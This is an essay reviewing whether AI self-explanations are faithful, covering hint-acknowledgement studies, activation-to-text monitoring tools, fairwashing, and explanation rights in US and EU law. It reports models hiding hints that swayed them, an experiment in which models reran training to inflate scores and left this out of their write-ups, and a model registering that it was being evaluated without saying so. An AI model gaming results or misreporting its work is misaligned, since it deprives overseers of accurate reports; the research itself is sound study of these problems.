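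The steps a model writes before its answer can also be wrong or unnecessary. A model may calculate the third side of a triangle as 16 in one step, then use the correct value of 13 in a later step without noting the correction. Researchers also deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working on the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues explain that many parts of a network work on a problem at once, often by several routes to the same answer, while a written account usually follows only one. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from smaller models.

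*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be more accurate when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing long after they have reached an answer. This is a concern in hiring because a model may not need to write anything down to rank one CV above another. Its written reasoning could therefore be a justification for a ranking it had already made.

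Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, the reasoning must disclose every critical influence, and the reasoning must be sound. They call these conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. The second statement seems right. If a model ranked April last because of a fallacy and included the fallacy in its explanation, the explanation would be true, and April could use it to challenge the ranking.

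Many researchers still assume that a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of them contained a method or safety argument that depended on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Planting an influence and looking for it in the explanation

Experimenters can test self-explanations by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They then calculate

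Acknowledgement rate = switches in which the explanation acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test, rearranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to support it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

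In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints in the prompts of two reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training on reasoning may still have helped, since in a separate study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained in this way.

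*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the Anthropic test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five changed the models' answers 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it.

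Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
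| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most on the professor hint. The first method used Sonnet to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, so reasoning that mentioned the professor but claimed to reach the same answer independently could fail the first method and pass the second. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the second method, with 98.9%, but seventh by the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%.

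DeepSeek-R1 had an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% with the Sonnet judge, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier study, and that the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single acknowledgement rate unless they also know which hints and scoring method the study used.

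Some switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Reordering the options produced 186 switches in almost 6,000 attempts, a rough guide to how often a model might move to the target answer by chance. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were also chance, and none of these mentioned the hint, the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model otherwise answers correctly and making them open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

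Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the flagged explanations were faithful by other measures. A hint can also change the written working, which then changes the answer, even if the working never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that models mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation to answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

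The objection matters to researchers who want to know whether written reasoning affects a model's answer. It doesn't help April much, because an explanation that omits her race can mislead her even if everything it mentions affected the answer.

The acknowledgement rate is how often a model's explanation cites a factor that influenced its decision. It determines how much a reader can infer from an explanation that doesn't mention race. If race had no influence, the probability that the explanation omits it is about 1. If race did have an influence, that probability is 1 minus the acknowledgement rate. At a rate of 25%, the omission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.75, or about 1.3, in favour of race having had no influence. The ratio is about 3.3 at a rate of 69.7% and about 10 at 89.9%. An explanation that does cite race is probably much stronger evidence that race had an influence,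 because a model that ignored race would rarely report using it.

These figures are based on the assumption that models acknowledge race as often as they acknowledge hints in exam questions, which is doubtful because the rates vary so much between hints. Her employer could also test for the influence of race more directly by running April's application again with only her race changed, just as the experimenters ran the model with and without a hint to find out whether it changed the answer. Explanations are more useful when nobody has thought of the influence in advance.

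### What the final answer leaves out

People who use a reasoning model may read its final answer but not its working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models chose the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the working in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B was the most extreme case, as its working contained such words 93% of the time but none of its 819 final answers did.

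The search counted words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily occur in long working for other reasons, so it may exaggerate the difference. Even so, final answers contained these words only about a third of the time. If the acknowledgement rate for race were the same, a final answer that didn't mention race would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

Longer explanations can have the same gap. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a better technique for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable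 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's did not mention them at all.

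Both write-ups also explained in detail how the new methods worked, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher by partly reimplementing the technique from the human paper, which it had probably seen in training but did not mention.

Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" about the methods. A reader who checked the description of each mechanism might have found no errors and still believed that the mechanism was new and useful. The researchers found the problems by examining the results and transcripts, but could not tell how far the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. The experiment covers one task and a handful of models, so it doesn't establish how common such write-ups are. It shows that a model can give a detailed and comprehensible explanation of a method that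 doesn't work.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Tests that use hints are informative only if the model follows the hints, and more capable models do so less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a different test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's record, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then reads the record of another patient that differs in at most two features. It predicts the first model's answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

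Normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved the average result across five predictors for every model, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. People also seem to benefit. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth found that explanations made participants more accurate and more confident, although the size of the effect depended on how the questions were altered.

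An explanation could help a predictor without drawing on special knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by less for the other four families. This is consistent evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but the other models' explanations still provided 88 to 95% of the gain. Like the Confabulator in the 2017 proposal, the unrelated model had only the input and the output. Most of the benefit may therefore come from sensible guesses about how a language model would decide, which a model can make about itself or another model.

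Explanations sometimes misled the predictors. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, all five predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Explanations also helped least on moral dilemmas, where the gain was 6%. But the researchers did not find that models generally concealed social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, explanations were no more likely to mislead the predictors if race, sex or age differed between the two records than if it was the same.

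Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations more directly by having the model propose a change to the input that would alter its answer, then making that change and checking whether the answer changes. The researchers separately measure whether the change involves evidence that people consider relevant. A model could correctly predict what would alter its answer and still rely on something that shouldn't matter.

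A high predictive gain, like a high fidelity score, does not show that a model decides well, since a model that openly discriminated would be easy to predict. It also does not show what inside the model caused a decision. In the postcode case, the innocent explanation would predict the rankings of the fair and unfair systems equally well.

### Checking self-explanations against internal activity

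Developers have tried to train models to explain themselves more accurately. According to Barez and colleagues, Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistencies in training, with only partial success. On complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that did not describe what caused the answer. *CRoS* rewards models according to how they respond to scrambled versions of their own reasoning, and reports improvements in accuracy and faithfulness. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on more specific data. Developers can check these reports when they know which behaviours they trained.

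Researchers sometimes need to examine a model's internal activity to tell whether its explanation is accurate. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation ending in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

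This kind of analysis takes a lot of work, so researchers have built tools that translate internal activity directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It starts with an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the activation. Another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

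Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit revealed cases in which the model represented that someone was evaluating it but did not mention this in its output, and the researchers corroborated such findings with independent methods. The method's descriptions can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation.

The method partly resembles Baum and colleagues' 2017 mechanism. The activation corresponds to the Extractor's record, the verbaliser proposes a readable text as the Confabulator does, and the reconstructor, like the Matchmaker, tests whether the text matches the record. The verbaliser has an advantage over the Confabulator because it can access the system's internal state. Reconstruction also provides a measurable test, which the 2017 proposal lacked.

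A text can pass that test without being true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "the applicant enjoys sailing" whenever the activation represents a certain postcode, and the reconstructor learns to decode the phrase. The reconstruction would be accurate even though the description was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording, in artificial tests where the researchers knew the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful or understandable text, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

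Plausible wording is also weak evidence here because of how the training starts. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the verbaliser first learns from Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. It can therefore write a sensible description of what the model has just read without having learned to convey anything more specific.

A better test is whether the descriptions reveal things that the model cannot or will not report when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries this with Qwen3-8B and English essays by people with nine different native languages. The researchers ask the model for each writer's native language in 32 ways, giving it either the essay or descriptions of its internal activity while reading the essay. If the model answers more accurately with the descriptions, they contain something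 that direct questions miss.

Even a true description may not answer April's question. It might show that the model inferred her race from her postcode, but not that the inference affected her ranking. To test for an effect, researchers would have to change the relevant activity, as they did with the Othello network, and see whether her ranking changed. Under the 2017 proposal, an explanation would give the goals and information that actually produced a decision. A description of one internal state provides at most some of that information.

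Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards tools of this kind. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team expects written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors on deployed models that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

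## Explanations given by parties with an interest in the verdict

When April asks why she came last, the answer comes from an employer that will have less trouble if the ranking looks fair. The vendor that sold the system has a similar interest. Both may be honest, but April has to consider what they would have told her if the system were unfair.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on this. Suppose half of all hiring systems are fair, and a fair one yields a clean explanation, meaning one that cites only acceptable reasons, 95% of the time. If unfair systems do so only 20% of the time, then

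P(fair | clean explanation) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

A clean explanation therefore raises the probability that the system is fair from 50% to about 83%. If unfair systems yield clean explanations 90% of the time, the probability rises only to about 51%. The likelihood ratio is 4.75 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second. April might read exactly the same words in both cases, so reading them more carefully won't tell her which case she is in.

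### Fairwashing and its effect on verdicts

Fairwashing means explaining an unfair system in a way that makes it look fair. Bigdeli et al. connect the risk to simplification. An explanation that people can understand has to leave something out, and that may include the unfairness. An explanation can therefore fairwash a system with false statements or with only true ones.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far such explanations change people's verdicts. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant must wait in jail until trial. The students first looked at 37 facts about defendants and marked which ones a computer model should use or ignore. Race and gender were the clearest choices to ignore. The students most wanted the model to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in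 court.

The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, which the students did not want used, and ignored the two facts they most wanted included. Its predictions were correct for 83% of the defendants in the test data, and it was simple enough for students to read. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

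| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Agreement with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with both kinds of fact | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

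The students reacted sensibly to the explanations they read. Those who saw race and gender in them rejected the model, those who didn't mostly accepted it, and their written comments gave the same reason. But both groups were judging the same model. Those who accepted it had all read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, which evidently did not deter them. The three explanations also had almost the same fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's outputs, so a buyer who checked that score would not have noticed the problem either. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even if it always agrees with the model.

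Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but a difference between roughly one in ten and nine in ten is very unlikely to be chance. A more serious limitation is that everyone judged the same bad model. The experiment therefore shows that people can be too ready to accept an unfair system, but not how the same kinds of explanation would affect their verdict on a fair one.

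The six remaining students could explore the model for themselves, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that it matters who chooses the questions.

### When the parties' interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the problem goes beyond a few dishonest companies. It distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. The context is cooperative when a company builds a skin-cancer detector, because the company and the doctors who use it both want to find its mistakes. It is adversarial when a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination. The bank knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it benefits from an explanation that leaves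 nothing to challenge.

People often accept explanations from others who have something to gain. According to Bordt and colleagues, this works when the relationship continues and the listener can test what they hear, because someone who gives false explanations will eventually lose the listener's trust. Someone refused a bank loan usually gets one explanation, has no way to test it, and may never deal with the bank again.

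The bank also has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues think a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, only various summaries of how it responds to its inputs. This is a practical relative of explanatory underdetermination, and their experiments show how much room it leaves:

- They applied four explanation methods to one person's result from one income-prediction model. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the most weight to capital gains.
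- In a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual.
- Two models of diabetes gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain them quite differently even where they agreed.
- They trained one breast-cancer classifier properly, so that it was right 96% of the time, and another on random labels. It was hard to tell from the SHAP explanations which was which.

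A bank can make an unfair system look fair without inventing anything, by showing only the cleanest of several explanations. Suppose that each method yields a clean explanation for 20% of unfair systems and 95% of fair ones, and that the bank can try ten methods whose results are independent. At least one result will be clean for 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of unfair systems, and for practically all fair ones. If the bank shows only the cleanest result, the probability that its system is fair rises from 50% to just 53%. Real methods are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a bank may also have far more than ten explanations to choose from.

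Bordt and colleagues conclude that, in adversarial contexts, post hoc explanations of single decisions are at best trivial and at worst harmful, because they can make people believe that a decision was objective when it was not.

This conclusion is too broad, because the hundred counterfactuals for a credit applicant can all be true. If the bank tells him that he would have got the loan with 5,000 euros more in income, he learns a fact about the model that he can act on, even if the bank preferred it to a more embarrassing fact about his postcode. The argument does show that he can't infer much from what the explanation leaves out, and he would need that inference to rule out discrimination.

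Few relationships are purely cooperative or adversarial. Bordt and colleagues treat a system's developer and the organisation that uses it as one party, since their interests typically align. But those interests can differ. Herbert, for example, may have to answer for any discrimination, while the vendor wants him to renew the contract.

### Fixed methods, access for auditors and independent checks

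A regulator could limit lenders' choice by specifying in advance which explanation method they must all use, with which settings and comparison data. Bordt and colleagues object that nobody can show one reasonable method to be more correct than another. But the regulator does not have to identify the correct method to take the choice away from lenders, as long as the required method is reasonable and the same for everyone. A harder problem is that lenders still choose the model. Among several equally accurate models, a lender could pick the one whose explanations look best under the required method.

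Another reply is to give outside examiners access to the system. Bordt and colleagues agree that this would help, but think it would make the provider's explanations redundant. An examiner who can submit made-up applications and see the results can measure directly how the system treats different groups. An examiner who can also read the code and training data can check whether the bank ran its explanation method properly, but still cannot say that the resulting explanation is the correct one. In both cases, Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the provider's explanations and run their own tests.

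That advice suits an examiner who already suspects that race or gender affects the decisions better than one who doesn't know where to look, since even a self-serving explanation may contain something worth testing. Bordt and colleagues also accept that an examiner's tests may closely resemble explanation methods, provided the examiner designs and runs them, so their objection is to the provider's control. Made-up applications can't settle every question either. In the postcode case, an examiner would have to look inside the system. Examining the code and data of a system built by a large team takes a lot of time and skilled people, and Bordt and colleagues warn that it may be impossible in practice.

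An independent check can also restore some of the explanation's value as evidence. In the earlier case, 90% of unfair systems and 95% of fair ones yield clean explanations. Suppose an examiner checks every clean explanation and rejects 80% of those from unfair systems and, by mistake, 5% of those from fair ones. A clean explanation that passes then has a likelihood ratio of (0.95 × 0.95)/(0.90 × 0.20), or about 5, which brings the probability that the system is fair back to about 83%. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the examiner's skill and independence, so April would need to know who the examiner was and how often they had been right.

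If society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning opaque models for the decision and requiring simple ones, as Rudin also recommends. They expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research testing this when the parties' interests conflict.

### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

Under 1976 amendments to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as a case study in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

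According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender's stated reasons for denying credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This requires fidelity and a limited form of completeness. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can satisfy the rule by citing "length of credit history" without telling the applicant how long a history would have been enough.

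Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the notices. Legislators expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that applicants could improve their position or correct mistakes in their records. Because applicants cannot check the reasons they are given, the first purpose depends on lenders believing that a false reason could get them into trouble.

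These duties remain in force, although the rules around them have changed. In 2022 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, stated that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups, whatever the lender intended. The rule kept the required notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of characteristics such as race. An applicant who relies on Regulation B now probably has to show something about the lender's reasons. This makes the accuracy of the stated reasons more important, but it also means that a lender that does discriminate has more to lose by stating its reasons truthfully.

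Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing the reasons, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It works in four steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in risk score between the applicant and the reference among the factors. Each factor's share is its average effect over every order in which the factors could switch from the reference values to the applicant's.
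4. Report the factors with the largest shares.

The result depends on the reference profile. Suppose an applicant has three missed payments and a two-year credit history. If people who only just qualify have one missed payment and a three-year history, the missed payments could be the main shortfall. The short history could come first if the reference is instead someone with one missed payment and a fifteen-year history. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the borderline, because the notice should explain why the applicant did not qualify. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure permits such a reference, but the researchers' illustration uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input.

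The third step can also hide useful information. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Share under the procedure | Fall in risk score if only this factor changed |
|---|---|---|
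| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries, yet correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose the model added 4 points when *either* of the first two factors was bad, and both were. Changing only one would leave the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of it to either factor, even though they jointly caused it.

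Neither ranking is dishonest, and Regulation B does not require any one method for selecting reasons. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning a factor might therefore find a defensible procedure that ranked it low. Shanklin and colleagues want anyone who uses a procedure to state and justify such choices, which would at least let a regulator see them.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

In the European Union, the main existing right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

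A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, she received information showing her credit standing as very good, with a comment that certain data about her had been given "equal weighting". Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets protected the rest. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the explanation contradicted the refusal, so a false explanation consistent with the refusal would not have alerted her.

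An expert for the court in Vienna recommended giving CK her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether her right to an explanation included being able to verify it.

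The Court held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her express her view and contest the decision. Baum and colleagues drew the same distinction between a rationalizing explanation and a log of artificial neurons, though the Court did not require anyone to attribute reasons to the software. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to CK.

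The judgment therefore requires an explanation to be faithful, comprehensible and assessable for the purpose of contesting the decision. It is less clear on whether anyone must verify the explanation. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically exclude access when trade secrets are involved. This means an independent body sees the material, but the Court described that body's task as balancing rights, not as testing whether the explanation is true.

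The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have altered the result. Bordt and colleagues' experiments show the weakness of this option. If a hundred different changes would have altered the result, the company can choose which to mention. It could truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have secured the contract, without adding that people at other addresses needed less income.

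The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA*, interpreted this broadly. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The right may not apply when a recruiter considers a ranking and then makes a real decision of his own.

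Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The accompanying recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so a human may also take part in the decision. High-risk uses include employment, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and credit scoring, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

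The wording of Article 86 does not explicitly mention accuracy. A court could well decide that a false explanation is not "meaningful", but the US rule and the Court of Justice's judgment are clearer on this point. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a law journal article, also finds structural weaknesses in how Article 86 handles enforcement and accountability.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that a July 2026 amendment left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not postpone Article 86, but it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk and the duties of their providers. On one reading, the right has no practical effect until then, because no system yet counts as high-risk. On the other, April's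 employer may already owe her an explanation, although the vendor does not yet owe the employer the information needed to give one.

Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer that keeps using an older, unchanged system might therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

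### Contesting one decision and judging the whole system

The three duties differ in their wording and status, but each gives one person an explanation of one decision.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | What the person must receive | Criteria this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse action notice | In force | The principal reasons for refusing credit | Fidelity, and completeness as to the principal reasons |
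| GDPR right of access | In force, with the Court's interpretation from February 2025 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Fidelity, comprehensibility, and enough information to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not postponed, but the high-risk classification on which it depends starts in December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Comprehensibility, and fidelity by implication |

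Such explanations can help people contest decisions. An applicant may discover that a lender used someone else's debts or an old address, and can prove the mistake with her own documents without knowing how the system treats anyone else.

These explanations are much weaker evidence about the system as a whole. Suppose April's employer tells her truthfully that she ranked last because she has only two years of experience. She cannot tell whether the system overlooked the same shortcoming in white applicants, because she has seen no explanations of their results. To find out, she would need to compare her case with others. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert recommended would have allowed such a comparison, which is also why it raised privacy problems.

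Applicants could pool their explanations, and Bordt and colleagues describe collecting decisions jointly as a limited form of access to the system. If a lender told a rejected applicant that a short credit history was decisive but approved another applicant with an even shorter one, the two could ask why. The lender might have a good answer, but the applicants could check it against both of their cases.

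Public bodies are better placed to make such comparisons. Under the amended AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about a system through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider or the organisation using the system. Much of that documentation will not exist until the postponed duties apply.

A duty to explain might also improve systems without producing much evidence about them. If lenders remove a discriminatory factor to avoid disclosing it, fewer systems will be unfair. In the illustrative calculation, this changes the starting probability but not the likelihood ratio. Suppose the duty raised the share of fair systems from 50% to 70%, while the unfair ones still produced clean explanations 90% of the time. A clean explanation would then raise the probability of fairness from 70% to only about 71%.

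## Whether explanations help people tell sound systems from unsound ones

A true and readable explanation may not change how people act. An explanation can also make them more willing to rely on a system whether or not the system is right. Neither outcome helps Herbert, who needs to follow the hiring system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### The gap that explanations should widen

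Researchers can measure this ability as the difference between two rates:

Reliance gap = P(person follows the output | it is right) − P(person follows the output | it is wrong)

For whole systems, the equivalent measure is average trust in good systems minus average trust in bad ones. If explanations widen this gap, they help people tell good systems from bad ones.

Suppose doctors follow 70% of a skin-cancer classifier's correct results and 40% of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If explanations raise both rates by 10 points, the doctors rely on the classifier more but are no better at telling its correct results from its wrong ones. If explanations leave the first rate at 70% and cut the second to 20%, the gap grows to 50 points, even though the doctors follow the classifier less often.

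The accuracy of the doctors' decisions is an imperfect substitute for the gap between how often they follow the classifier's right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones, because accuracy can rise just from following a mostly reliable system more often. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time and can only answer "cancer" or "no cancer". If the doctors follow both its right and wrong answers 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises from 68% to 74%, but the gap stays the same. Telling them the classifier's test results might have improved their accuracy as much.

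Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to test whether people trust better models more than worse ones. They chose this comparison because they think nobody can verify that people's trust exactly matches a system's trustworthiness. In one scenario, participants compare two programs that read handwritten digits with the same accuracy. Visual explanations show that one program is uncertain about badly written digits and the other about clearly written ones. Participants who understand the explanations should trust the first program more.

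Many studies ask participants about their trust in a system, which is simpler than testing whether they can tell a sound system from an unsound one. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, which gives preliminary results from a review of 229 papers, found that researchers usually measured trust this way and seldom used standard scales.

### The hypothesis that explainability facilitates trust

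Kästner and colleagues call the assumption that explainability is a suitable way to facilitate trust the "Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis". The reasoning is that people have a reason to trust a system if they understand how it reaches its outputs and find that this fits their idea of a good decision.

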